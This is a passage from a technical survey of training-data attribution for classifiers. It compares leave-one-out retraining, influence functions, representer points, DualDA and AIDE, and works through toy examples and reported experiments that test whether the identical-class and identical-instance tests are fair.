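Exact leave-one-out passes the instance test at only two of the five points, the two support vectors. It passes the class test at four of the five. For positive test points up to about 2.43, the example at 1 has the largest effect. Beyond that, the example at −1 does.

The class-test failure also depends on the gap between −1 and −9. The example at 1 has a close replacement at 2, but the nearest replacement for the example at −1 is at −9. If the second negative were at −2 instead, deleting −1 would lower the score at 4 only to 3, and the example at 1 would have the largest effect. The instance test would still fail. In this classifier, then, failing the instance test is normal for any example away from the boundary, while failing the class test requires a boundary example from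 the other class that is hard to replace.

### The result depends on the quantity

A deletion could change quantities other than the score, and the table gives several of them for the test point at 4. The log loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-f})$, and the probability comes from treating the score as a logit.

| Quantity at 4 | All examples | Without 1 | Without −1 | First in a signed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
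| Score | 4 | 2.33 | 1.6 | −1 |
| Log loss | 0.018 | 0.093 | 0.184 | −1 |
| Probability of positive | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.83 | −1 |
| Hinge loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | All tie |
| Predicted class | Positive | Positive | Positive | All tie |
| Distance to the boundary | 4 | 3.5 | 8 | 1 |

For a positive test point, log loss always falls and probability always rises as the score rises, so both must agree with the score. A support vector machine uses hinge loss in training, and by that measure no single deletion matters to this test point.

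Distance gives a different answer because the score is the distance divided by half the width of the strip. Deleting the example at −1 doubles the distance from 4 to 8, but it also makes the strip five times as wide, so the score falls. If a fall in distance counts as a loss of support, the example at 1 is the strongest proponent and the one at −1 is the strongest opponent. A signed ranking by distance therefore passes the class test, but it still fails the instance test because deleting the example at 4 has no effect. An absolute ranking by distance puts −1 first again, because a change of 4 is larger than a change of 0.5.

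The right quantity depends on the purpose. Distance measures how much the input would have to change before the model changed its answer, and by that standard the example at −1 makes the prediction less secure. The score and the log loss measure how strongly the model favours its answer. Log loss is the natural choice for a network trained on log loss, and Karthikeyan and Søgaard also define the leave-one-out effect in terms of the loss. Treating a support vector machine's score as a logit is a further assumption, because training never fitted the score to probabilities.

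How serious the objection looks also depends on which quantity is measured. In the five-point example, deleting −1 makes the log loss about ten times as large, but the prediction remains positive with a probability of 83%. The effect is large compared with those of the other deletions, but it matters little to a user who wants to know whether the answer would have been different.

Lee faced the same choice when extending Cook's distance, a standard measure of influence in regression, to support vector machines. Lee defines three measures over the whole training set: the share of predicted classes that change, the average squared change in the score, and the average squared change in the loss. In the five-point example, deleting −1 changes only its own predicted class, and deleting 1 changes none. The average squared change in the score is 14.6 for −1 and 2.3 for 1. By all three measures,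 including the one based on hinge loss, −1 is the most influential example in this training set. This ranking reflects influence on the model as a whole and does not explain any particular prediction.

### When both classes teach the rule

Karthikeyan and Søgaard object to the class test because an example of class B can be evidence for predicting class A. Their argument doesn't use support vectors. It concerns tasks that separate one class from everything else, such as finding cats in images or strings that contain the letter a. A model learns such a rule from a pattern that appears consistently in one class and not in the other, so it learns from examples of both classes.

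A toy learner shows how this works. It considers only rules of the form "yes if the string contains this letter", keeps every rule that fits the training data, and answers by a vote among them. The training strings are "bat" and "cab", labelled yes, and "big" and "rob", labelled no. "Bat" and "cab" share the letters a and b, and the two "no" strings rule out b, so only the correct rule, "yes if the string contains a", remains. The learner therefore answers "no" for the test string "tub", which has no a.

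| String removed | Label | Letters that still fit | Votes for "no" on "tub" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | a | 100% |
| bat | Yes | a, c | 100% |
| cab | Yes | a, t | 50% |
| big | No | a | 100% |
| rob | No | a | 100% |

Only deleting "cab", a "yes" string, weakens the answer "no" for "tub". Without "cab", the remaining examples don't determine whether the important letter in "bat" is the a or the t. The most influential example for "tub" therefore comes from the other class, so a correct leave-one-out score fails the class test.

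The "no" strings matter, but each can replace the other. Deleting both would bring back the letter b and cut the vote for "no" to 50%. Such redundancy is likely to be common in one-against-the-rest tasks, because the rest is usually the larger class and many of its members rule out the same wrong patterns.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard go further, saying that members of the two classes are equally important for learning the rule. Neither example supports that as a general claim, since importance depends on which training examples can replace others. The weaker claim is enough to refute the argument that Hanawa and colleagues made in June 2020. Even if generalising draws on examples of the same class, the single most influential example need not belong to that class, because the model also had to learn what distinguishes the class from the others.

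Some failures of the class test may not be cases of useful contrast. It is hard to see what contrast the model could have learned from the sports item that the influence function returned for the headline about Google. A few examples with large gradients came first for many test points, but that alone doesn't show whether the rankings were wrong, because a few examples also determine every prediction in a support vector machine. Only retraining without those examples could show whether they affected so many of the model's predictions.

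### Is a dog a reason for "cat"?

Hanawa and colleagues later defended the class test by arguing that users won't accept a picture of a dog as the reason for the answer "cat". This may well be true, but it doesn't address Karthikeyan and Søgaard's objection. They are concerned with which examples the model's answer depends on, and it can depend on examples that users find unconvincing.

If the requirement is only about what to show users, any score can meet it. A developer can compute exact leave-one-out effects, hide every example from the other classes, and show the highest-scoring examples that remain. In the five-point example, this would put the example at 1 first, and the user would never learn that the example at −1 had the largest effect. The filtered list passes the class test at every test point, however good or bad the scores are. Used this way, the class test is a rule for displaying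 explanations.

The defence also assumes that the explanation presents the dog as a similar case. "This is a cat because that is a dog" makes little sense, but "This is a cat, and it would have had to look more like that dog for the answer to change" is sensible, and people often explain decisions that way. The user may object to the dog because the explanation doesn't describe its role. Hanawa and colleagues leave room for this by listing counter-examples among the kinds of explanation that still need their own evaluation.

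The identical-class test remains reasonable for similarity-based explanation, because an example of a dog is a poor precedent for classifying something as a cat, but it is not a good test of whether a method has found the most influential example.

### Showing support and contrast separately

An explanation can also show both kinds of example and mark which is which. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) starts from influence-function scores and sorts the training examples by whether their influence is positive or negative and whether their label matches that of the test point.

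| | Same label | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive influence | Support: similar cases with the same outcome | Support by contrast: cases the input would have to resemble to get the other outcome |
| Negative influence | Oppose by contrast: cases of the same class that the input does not resemble | Oppose: similar cases with the other outcome |

The class test requires the strongest example with positive influence to be in the support cell. AIDE also treats the support by contrast cell as a legitimate source of support. If AIDE measured influence by the exact change in log loss in the five-point example, it would place the training example at 1 under support and the one at −1 under support by contrast. If it used distance instead, the example at −1 would move to the oppose cell, so even the four-way division depends on the quantity measured.

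Nematov and colleagues use a text message that a classifier correctly marked as spam to show why explanations need contrast. The influence function's top four examples were nearly identical spam messages. All four would pass the class test, but they tell the user only that similar texts were labelled spam. For a correct prediction, AIDE shows the support and support-by-contrast lists so that the user can see where the boundary lies. It shows the support and oppose lists for an ambiguous prediction, and all four lists for a wrong one.

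AIDE first discards examples whose influence isn't extreme, then chooses a list for each cell by weighing influence, closeness to the test point and variety. In the experiments, closeness had a weight of 0.8 and influence only 0.2, so a distant boundary example such as −1 could lose its place to a less influential example closer to the test point. This makes the lists easier to interpret but less reliable for identifying which example matters most.

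Nematov and colleagues tested whether AIDE reflects what a model has learned by planting labelling rules in a collection of text messages. For one rule, they added 110 French messages and labelled 88 as spam and 22 as not spam. French test messages should then get support from the messages that follow the rule and opposition from those that break it. The table gives the share of examples in the positive list that follow the rule and the share in the negative list that break it.

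| Planted rule | AIDE | Influence function | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| French messages are spam | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.59 / 0.25 |
| Short messages with a question mark are spam | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.52 / 0.74 | 0.22 / 0.10 |
| Messages with four digits in a row are not spam | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.15 |

Relative influence does worst, although it did much better than the influence function on Hanawa and colleagues' class test. Nematov and colleagues explain that relative influence gives less weight to examples with high loss, and that the rule's followers and especially its breakers had high losses because their labels conflicted. A method can therefore do well on the class test but poorly at finding the examples behind a learned rule. However, the experiment counts only the support and oppose lists, so it provides no evidence that support by contrast finds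 the right examples.

*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) replaces a network's last layer with a support vector machine and splits its class score into contributions from training examples, much as representer points do. Each support vector contributes its similarity to the test input times a weight, which is positive if the example belongs to the explained class and negative if it belongs to another. Training examples that aren't support vectors contribute zero, which keeps the explanations short.

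Such contributions can differ from leave-one-out effects even in the five-point example. Both support vectors have a weight $\alpha$ of 0.5, so at 4 the example at 1 contributes $0.5 \times 1 \times 4 = 2$, and the example at −1 contributes $-0.5 \times (-1) \times 4 = 2$. If 10 is added to every input, the boundary moves with the data, and all the predictions and leave-one-out effects stay the same. But the contributions become 77 and −63, and a constant of −10 brings the total back to 4. The negative example now counts as strong evidence against the prediction, only because the inputs were shifted.

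Many networks pass only non-negative features to the last layer. In these networks, examples from the other class can never contribute positively in DualView, so the top example has the predicted class whenever any support vector of that class shares a feature with the test input. Yolcu and colleagues use the class test as a minimal requirement for attribution methods, but DualView passes it almost automatically in this setting because of how its formula assigns signs.

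### Wrong predictions and wrong labels

When a prediction is wrong, a developer usually wants to know which training examples led to the error. Hanawa and colleagues say that those examples should be ranked first, but their class test accepts only a top-ranked example from the class the model wrongly predicted.

The ranking then depends on the test point's label. For two classes and log loss, Nematov and colleagues prove that switching the label reverses the sign of every influence and multiplies its size by a constant. Suppose a model gives a dog a 90% probability of being a cat. A training example with an influence of 1 when the test point is labeled "cat" has an influence of −9 when the test point is labeled "dog". Because the strongest proponent of the wrong label is the strongest opponent of the right one, a developer who uses the true label has to look for it at the bottom of a signed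 ranking, but the identical-class test uses only the top.

Looking at examples from only one class may also hide the cause of an error. Nematov and colleagues cite a model that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which was common in pictures of wolves. If the model calls a husky in snow a wolf, the supporting examples from the wolf class would be wolves in snow. A user who saw only those might conclude that the husky looks like a wolf. If the user also saw huskies without snow, which support the prediction by contrast, the background would stand out as the difference between the two groups. The class test requires the top-ranked example to be a wolf, so it favours the evidence that is easier to misread.

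Mislabelled examples create a different problem, because the class test checks the label and not what the image shows. If a training photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", ranking it first for the prediction "cat" passes the test. The user then sees a picture of a dog given as the reason for "cat", which the plausibility argument is meant to prevent. Hanawa and colleagues point out that users may not trust a prediction whose supporting evidence is mislabelled, but their test can't detect such evidence when the incorrect label matches the prediction.

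A mislabelled example can also support a correct prediction from the other side of the boundary. Suppose the example at −1 is actually positive but was mislabelled as negative. The model still correctly classifies the test point at 4 as positive, and by log loss the mislabelled example is still the strongest support for that prediction. A developer cleaning the data would want to see that example first, but someone who only wants a reason to trust the prediction would be better served by the example at 1 or the copy at 4.

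## Whether deep networks depend on support vectors

A support vector machine depends on a few boundary examples because its loss is zero for every example correctly classified beyond the margin. Most classification networks train on log loss, which never reaches zero, so every example keeps some influence. The support-vector objection therefore applies to networks only if their training reaches a similar solution. Theory gives a reason to expect this of a network's last layer, and some measurements agree, but the case for the whole network is much weaker.

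### How gradient descent widens the margin

In 2018, Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on log loss turns a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin solution if a straight boundary can separate the classes. Researchers call this tendency an implicit bias of the training procedure because the loss has no margin term.

The bias arises from how much each training example contributes to a step. For a classifier $f(x) = w^\top x$ with labels of $+1$ and $-1$, example $i$ pushes $w$ in proportion to

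$$(1 - p_i)\, y_i x_i, \qquad 1 - p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y_i f(x_i)}},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the example's own label. Once every example is on the correct side, making $w$ longer always lowers the loss, so $w$ grows without limit. Every $1 - p_i$ then shrinks towards zero, but it shrinks exponentially faster for examples far from the boundary than for those close to it.

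The five-point example shows how quickly distant points lose influence. Its positive points lie at 1, 2 and 4, and its negative points at −1 and −9. Suppose the boundary is already at 0, so that $f(x) = cx$, and $c$ grows during training. The table compares the points' pushes with the push from the point at 1, which always equals the push from the point at −1.

| $c$ | Probability the model gives the label at 1 | Push from 2 | Push from 4 |
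|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0001 | less than $10^{-12}$ |

By the last row, only the examples at 1 and −1 still push $w$ noticeably. The direction of $w$ then depends only on the nearest examples, as in a support vector machine.

Getting that far takes a long time, because $c$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Raising $c$ from 3 to 10 takes roughly $e^7$, or about 1,100, times as many steps. The proof also assumes that the steps are small, that training doesn't penalise large weights, and that the inputs stay fixed. A penalty would stop $w$ from growing, so the examples at 2 and 4 would keep part of their push.

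A network's last layer is a linear classifier whose inputs are the features from the layers below. If the network classifies every training example correctly, those features are linearly separable, as the theorem requires. But the features keep changing during training, and most training runs stop long before the limit. Deleting an example and retraining the whole network also changes the features, and the theorem doesn't cover that change.

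In 2019, Lyu and Li extended the result to whole networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Training such a network leads towards a stationary point of a margin problem over all the layers. This guarantee is weaker because the problem can have many stationary points. Deleting an example beyond the edge of the margin can't change a support vector machine's solution, but it could send a network's training to a different stationary point.

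In *Deep Support Vectors*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for support vectors in trained image networks. They adapted the conditions that define a support vector machine's solution, chiefly that the parameters must be a weighted sum of the chosen examples' loss gradients. They left out the condition that makes the other examples dispensable, which is that every example beyond the margin has zero weight. Enforcing it would take too much computation, and they argue that their support vectors satisfy it anyway. They also report that they could partly rebuild a model from a single image per class. Those images were synthetic, so the result shows that a few images can hold a lot of information about a model, but not that the model depended on a few of its real training photographs.

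### Near-zero influence in the last layer

*On the Support Vector Effect in DNNs* (Amin and Khanna, 2023) provides the most direct evidence. Amin and Khanna treat training as two steps, in which the network first learns features and then fits a linear classifier to them. Because this classifier behaves like a support vector machine, attribution scores computed on the last layer identify only a few training examples as important for a prediction, and possibly the same few for every prediction. They call this the support vector effect.

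Their sparse representer theorem, stated informally, covers a network that stochastic gradient descent has trained to zero error. Any of its predictions is then a weighted sum of last-layer similarities to training examples,

$$\Phi(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, f_i^\top f_t,$$

in which fewer than $d$ of the weights $\alpha_i$ differ from zero. If $d$ is the number of last-layer features, then a network with 2,048 features and 50,000 training examples would have non-zero weights for at most about 4% of them. With only 2,000 training examples, the bound would rule out nothing.

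A count of this kind is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any vector of 2,048 numbers that is a weighted sum of training features can be written as a weighted sum of at most 2,048 of them, however the network was trained. It matters more whether the examples with non-zero weight are the ones whose deletion would change the model.

Amin and Khanna therefore also measured influence in practical networks, including ones with higher training error and ones trained with other optimisers. When they used last-layer features as the input, almost every training example had a memorisation score or measured influence near zero. When they used raw inputs and the whole model, the values were reasonably spread out. Feldman and Zhang had found the same contrast when they retrained only the last layer of their CIFAR-100 network.

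This narrows the objection to the tests. If deleting an example means refitting only the last layer with the features held fixed, a typical example will rarely be its own strongest influence, so an accurate score should often fail the identical-instance test. But Karthikeyan and Søgaard define the leave-one-out effect by retraining the model, and many examples clearly affect their own predictions when the model is retrained. Their drawing, in which a single plus sign determines the position of the boundary, describes a last layer better than it describes a whole network.

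Even for the last layer, near-zero influence doesn't prove that only a few boundary examples determine the boundary. Suppose the earlier layers map all the training cats to almost the same point. Every cat is then about equally close to the boundary, and deleting any one of them changes almost nothing because the others keep the boundary where it is. The last layer could have the widest possible margin without depending on any single example. An exact score would then give all the cats nearly the same tiny value, and noise would determine the result of the instance test. Deleting the few examples with non-zero influence and refitting the last layer would help distinguish the two cases.

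Influence can also be concentrated in a network that doesn't work like a support vector machine. *DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) cites 2022 work by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that only a small part of the training set affects the output at any one test point. This is compatible with the spread that Amin and Khanna measured, because different test points can depend on different examples. Feldman and Zhang's memorised photographs fit that description, since most of the test images they affected were each affected by only one of them. The support vector effect would instead make the same examples important for many test points.

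### The same explanation for a whole class

The formula of many attribution scores shows why the same examples keep coming first. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, write a score as

$$R(z_i, z_t) = \alpha_i\, K(x_i, x_t),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the importance of the training example to the model as a whole and $K$ measures its similarity to the test point. Representer points and the influence function have this form, and TracIn extends it to several checkpoints. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other form satisfies five conditions they consider desirable. One condition is that a training example with no effect on its own prediction must have no effect on any other prediction.

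A score can meet all five conditions that Tsai and colleagues set and still fail the identical-instance test, because the conditions don't require an example to be its own strongest influence. Suppose two training examples each have a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.5 to each other, with importances of 3 and 1. When the test input is a copy of the less important example, that example scores $1 \times 1 = 1$ and the other scores $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$.

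In gradient-based scores, a training example's importance usually comes from the slope of the loss at that example, which for log loss is the residual. Well-learned examples therefore get much less importance than those the network is less sure of, as they do under Grad-Dot. When all cats have fairly similar features, no test image will resemble a well-learned cat closely enough for that cat to outscore the ones the network is less sure of.

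Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found this problem in representer points. For four CIFAR-10 photographs that a ResNet (a standard image network) put in the same class, the method returned the same three training images in the same order. Sui et al. attribute this to the part of the score that doesn't depend on the test point, because it outweighs the small differences between test images of a class. In a model that separates horses from cars, that part alone largely predicted the ranking.

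If the three training images have the predicted class, all four explanations pass the identical-class test, and they also pass the top-10 version if the next seven images have that class. Yet they give a user no information about any of the four photographs beyond the class the model assigned. The identical-subclass test is better at detecting this problem. If ten classes are merged into two groups of five, a score that always returns the same image for a group would pass the identical-class test every time but would find the right subclass for only about a fifth of the test images.

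An identical list isn't necessarily wrong. In the five-point example, an exact ranking also returns −1 for every positive test point far enough from the boundary. Sui and colleagues object that such a list explains the class rather than the individual prediction.

They also question whether representer points explain the right model. The method refits the last layer with a penalty on large weights, and the user chooses the penalty's strength. For one test photograph, four strengths between 0.00001 and 0.1 produced three different top-ranked images. Their alternative starts from parameters close to the original model's and includes an inverse Hessian in the importance term, which reduces the advantage of examples with large errors. It returned different lists for the four photographs, and those lists stayed the same when they changed the alternative's main setting.

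The alternative did only slightly better at finding mislabelled training data. Sui and colleagues flipped 20–30% of the labels in three datasets, and the largest gain over representer points was about 3%, or around 60 more mislabelled images, when separating horses from cars. The small gain makes sense because a search for suspicious labels scores each training example against itself and involves no test point. A developer cleaning a dataset may therefore lose little by using a score whose explanations are nearly identical within a class.

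### Are the tests wrong, or the scores?

Karthikeyan and Søgaard agree with Amin and Khanna that a few boundary examples can dominate the scores, but the two pairs draw opposite conclusions. Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue that the prediction depends on these examples, so a test is bad if it rejects a score for ranking them first. Amin and Khanna argue that a score that keeps returning the same boundary examples works at the level of the class and does not explain the instance. In the extreme case they describe, the score could attribute every correct prediction of a class to a single mislabelled training example. They use the class and subclass tests as evidence for replacing such scores.

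The disagreement is partly about whether a score should give a useful explanation or find the example with the largest effect. But Amin and Khanna also make a causal argument: if influence is spread across the whole network and almost zero in the last layer, a last-layer score is a poor estimate of what retraining would do. Karthikeyan and Søgaard have no reason to reject this argument, which doesn't rely on either test. It applies only to last-layer scores, so it isn't a reason to abandon influence functions or TracIn when they cover the whole network.

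Amin and Khanna propose an alternative, prediction-as-embedding, which keeps the similarity in the formula and drops the importance. Earlier similarity scores compared features from the last hidden layer. Prediction-as-embedding goes one layer further and compares the model's class probabilities, ranking first the training example whose probabilities are closest to the test point's. It needs no gradients or access to the network's internals, and it leaves the model unchanged, whereas representer points refit the last layer. It is also very fast, since with ten classes it compares only ten numbers per example.

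Amin and Khanna evaluated it with the class and subclass tests on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, in which the model decides whether a photograph shows a vehicle. They also compared explanations for test images that were correctly predicted, wrongly predicted or mislabelled. They conclude that comparing predictions is often good enough, and call the method "simple yet profoundly effective" in *On the Support Vector Effect in DNNs*.

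The class test favours prediction-as-embedding because a network that fits its training data gives nearly every training example its own label as the most probable class. The training example with probabilities closest to the test point's will therefore almost always have the predicted class, unless the model was undecided about the test point. In this respect the method is a softer version of the baseline that scores training examples only by whether their label matches the prediction. Like any distance, it can fail the instance test only through a tie.

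With two classes, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the method compares images by a single number. If the model gives a test photograph of a ship a 97% probability of being a vehicle, a training lorry at 97% ranks above a training ship at 99%. The method can distinguish ships from lorries only if the model is consistently more confident about one of them. Grouping vehicles together also makes the subclass test less neutral, which is why Hanawa and colleagues merged their classes at random.

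More classes would give prediction-as-embedding more information for comparing images. A network that separates all ten CIFAR-10 classes might give one cat 5% for "dog" and another 5% for "frog", and those smaller probabilities could identify a useful resemblance. But two photographs can get the same probabilities for unrelated reasons, such as an animal's shape in one and the background in the other. The method therefore shows which training examples the model answers in the same way, but not which of them led the model to its answer.

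### Fitting a support vector machine to the last layer

Yolcu and colleagues accept the comparison with support vectors and build an attribution method on it. *DualXDA* develops their earlier DualView further. Its scoring method, DualDA, likewise puts a support vector machine in place of the last layer and scores each training example by its share of the class score:

$$w_c = \sum_i \lambda_{ic} f_i, \qquad R_c(z_i, x_t) = \lambda_{ic}\, f_i^\top f_t.$$

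Here $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$, and only examples of that class can have a positive coefficient $\lambda_{ic}$. A setting $C$ controls how heavily training penalises examples that fall inside the margin. Higher values of $C$ leave fewer examples with non-zero coefficients.

Yolcu and colleagues prove that an attribution score equals the effect of a tiny reduction in the example's training weight, unless the example lies exactly on the edge of the margin. In the five-point example, the only two examples that affect the model both lie on that edge. If $C$ is well above 0.5, slightly reducing the weight of the example at −1 changes nothing, because its coefficient of 0.5 is still allowed. Deleting it lowers the model's score at 4 by 2.4, and its share of that score is 2. The proof therefore connects the method to influence functions, but not to deletion for the examples on the edge.

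They tested nine methods on a small network for MNIST, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for Animals with Attributes 2, a collection of animal photographs. Each method scored the training set for 2,000 test images. The table gives the results for the animal photographs.

| Measure | DualDA | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Identical-class test | Perfect | Most below 0.2 |
| Identical-subclass test | Second best, with a low $C$ | None above 0.8 |
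| Finding mislabelled examples | Very good | Most reasonably good, representer points poor |
| Finding examples that teach a misleading shortcut | Perfect | Representer points 0.2, the rest close to zero |
| Predicting the outputs of models retrained on random subsets | Third best | |
| Choosing a small training set that preserves performance | Best | |
| Choosing examples whose removal harms performance | Second best on average, outside the top three when removing 10% | Small differences when removing 10% |

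DualDA's perfect score on the class test is its least informative result, because ResNet features are never negative, so DualDA, like DualView, passes almost automatically. The shortcut and retraining results are better evidence because the signs of the coefficients don't guarantee them. Averaged over all the measures, DualDA ranked first on the animal photographs, second on CIFAR-10 and fourth on MNIST.

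The low scores on the class test are harder to explain. Grad-Cos apparently scored low too, though it never fell below 0.97 in Hanawa and colleagues' experiments. Yolcu and colleagues compressed the gradients with random projections to save memory, and they describe Grad-Cos as a cosine between feature vectors, so differences in implementation may account for much of the gap. A method's score on the class test evidently depends on its implementation as much as on its formula.

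The best value of $C$ also depends on the task. Finding a shortcut works better when many examples have non-zero coefficients, probably because many training images contain the shortcut, while choosing a small training set works better when few examples have non-zero coefficients. A developer who must pick one value in advance may not get the best result in every row of the table.

DualDA's clearest advantage is speed. After a one-off fitting stage, it took between 0.2 and 4 milliseconds per test image across the three datasets. The slowest influence-function method took 35 minutes per test image on the animal photographs, even though it used only the last layer.

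*DualXDA* can also show which parts of the images are responsible for a score. In one case, a network correctly classified a photograph as a wolf, but a heatmap showed that the eyes and snout counted against that answer. The strongest supporting training examples were all wolves, and the strongest opposing ones were all foxes with similar faces, which explains why the face counted against "wolf". A user who saw only the top-ranked example from the predicted class would have missed the foxes.

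Yolcu and colleagues found that the fitted support vector machine and the original network had very similar last-layer weights, raw class scores and predictions on all three datasets. With a high $C$, 0.1% of the training examples accounted for all the attribution on the animal photographs. This seems to suggest that the network depends on very few examples.

However, representer points reproduced the original network about as well as support vectors did, while spreading the attribution over far more examples. Those extra examples were necessary, because keeping only the largest coefficients quickly made the copy worse. The same last layer therefore has both a sparse and a dense description, and which one a developer gets depends largely on the loss used to refit the layer. A good fit with few support vectors shows that a few examples are enough to describe the last layer, but not that the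 network would have turned out differently without them.

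## What retraining and planted examples can show

Retraining a network without an example is the direct way to find out whether the network would have turned out differently. Suppose a score ranks another training image above the copy of a test point. If deleting the other image and retraining changes the prediction more than deleting the copy does, the score is right and the identical-instance test is wrong. Otherwise, the score is wrong. This comparison only works if repeated retrainings give the same result, and for neural networks they often don't.

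### How much leave-one-out effects vary

Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured the disagreement on two tasks small enough that they could retrain the network for every training example. In the first, a small convolutional network distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, with 1,000 training and 200 test images from MNIST. In the second, it distinguished the letters A and B, with about 800 training and 200 test images from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten Latin and Cyrillic letters. The networks classified 95% to 100% of images correctly.

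They trained each network from four random initialisations and kept everything else the same, including the order of the training data. For each test image, they compared the scores of all the training examples between the networks in each of the six possible pairs. The table gives the average Pearson correlation, followed by the share of the top-scoring tenth that both networks had in common, which would be about 10% by chance.

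| Score | MNIST | CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.043 / 19% | 0.008 / 12% |
| Influence function | 0.023 / 26% | 0.000 / 27% |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.782 / 56% | 0.791 / 63% |
| Representer points | 0.862 / 62% | 0.628 / 64% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.782 / 59% | 0.617 / 63% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.955 / 55% | 0.963 / 35% |

Leave-one-out effects from two initialisations were almost unrelated. Changing the data order or batch size instead of the initialisation gave correlations no higher than 0.15. Karthikeyan and Søgaard point out that deleting an example changes every later state of the model, so the final change in loss mixes the example's own effect with the knock-on effects of a different training run. The easy tasks probably made this worse. When a model learns the difference between 0 and 1 from a thousand images, deleting one should change almost nothing, so most of the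 measured change is noise.

The high correlation for Grad-Cos doesn't show that it measures influence well. With two classes, the sign of the residual cosine depends only on whether two labels agree, so any two networks that make the same prediction will give broadly similar scores. A score that used only the label would have a correlation of exactly 1. The overlap between the two networks' top tenths is more informative, and on CoMNIST it was only 35%. If Grad-Cos fills the top tenth with images of the predicted class, picking at random within that class would already give an overlap of about 20%.

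Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining can't serve as a gold standard for neural networks. Yet their argument against the identical-instance test depends on how the decision boundary would change if an example were missing. The two positions are compatible if that change is averaged over many training runs, which is how they propose to define influence.

### Averaging over twenty networks

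Expected influence is a training example's average score over networks with different initialisations and data orders. The averages were computed from two separate sets of 20 networks and compared to see whether they were stable. The next table gives the Pearson correlation between the scores from two single networks, then between the two sets of averages.

| Score | MNIST | CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|
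| Leave-one-out effect | 0.238 → 0.595 | 0.004 → 0.007 |
| Influence function | 0.008 → 0.005 | 0.001 → −0.011 |
| TracIn, idealised | 0.411 → 0.667 | 0.241 → 0.820 |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.811 → 0.939 | 0.710 → 0.944 |
| Representer points | 0.896 → 0.995 | 0.500 → 0.943 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.759 → 0.960 | 0.532 → 0.865 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.929 → 0.996 | 0.988 → 1.000 |

Averaging stabilised every score except the influence function and, on CoMNIST, the leave-one-out effect. Even on MNIST, the two sets of averaged leave-one-out effects had only 26% of their top tenth in common. On CoMNIST the overlap was 10%, no more than expected by chance.

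How much averaging should help depends on how much of a single measurement is noise. If each measured effect is a stable part plus independent noise, and two single runs have a correlation of $\rho$, then two averages over $k$ runs have a correlation of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.004$, averaging over 20 networks should give only about 0.07, and reaching 0.5 would take about 250 networks. Each network must be retrained once for each of roughly 800 examples, so 250 networks would require about 200,000 trainings. If the true value of $\rho$ is zero, no number of networks would reach 0.5.

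The influence function did worse than this formula predicts. One possible reason is that a neural network's loss is almost flat in some directions, where the inverse Hessian produces very large scores. A few extreme scores could then dominate an average over 20 networks. Averaging ranks instead of raw scores might help, but these experiments don't test it.

The 200 test images were not copies of training examples. When a test input is a memorised copy, deleting the matching training example can have an effect many times larger than deleting any other, as it did for the unique question-answer pairs in Meeus and colleagues' experiments. Noise is a more serious problem for typical copies and new inputs, where critics of the two tests also expect correct scores to fail them.

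### Other targets for a score

Averaging over training runs measures how the training procedure depends on an example, rather than how one network does. Suppose half of the networks trained this way rely on example A for a certain prediction and the other half rely on example B. The average gives A and B equal credit, although each network relies on only one of them. A developer choosing data for the next training run wants the average, but someone explaining a decision by a network already in use needs to know which example that network relied on. Yolcu and colleagues make the same distinction and design their method for the particular trained network.

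The influence function may be more accurate for a particular network than the comparison with retraining suggests. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues compared its estimates with two targets. The correlation with the first, leave-one-out retraining, was 0.999 for logistic regression but 0.032 for a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. For the same perceptron, the correlation with the second target, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, was 0.974.

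This function starts from the trained parameters $\theta_s$ and looks for new parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j(\theta, \theta_s)\; -\; \frac{1}{n} L(z_i, \theta)\; +\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_s\rVert^2.$$

This objective makes the network unlearn one example while changing as little else as possible. The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs on the training data, where $D_j$ measures the change for example $j$. The second rewards a higher loss on the deleted example, and the third keeps the parameters close to their original values.

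Ordinary retraining differs from this in three ways. It starts from a fresh initialisation, so it may settle on a different solution. Nothing holds its parameters near the old ones. And if the original training stopped early, retraining for longer also changes the model for reasons unrelated to the deletion. Bae and colleagues found that these differences account for most of the mismatch. For most networks, the errors from linear approximation and from approximating the inverse Hessian were at least ten times smaller.

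Their result supports the influence function but not the identical-instance test. How far the parameters move from their old values depends on the loss gradient at the deleted example. A well-learned example has a small gradient, so unlearning it may hardly change its own prediction. Unlearning a harder example can change that prediction more, so the identical copy need not rank first under this target either.

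Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a target for people who have the finished model but no record of how it was trained. They ask how sensitive the model is to each training example, and they measure this by training it further. One way to write the measure is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(z_t, \theta^{+}_{-i})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(z_t, \theta^{+})\big],$$

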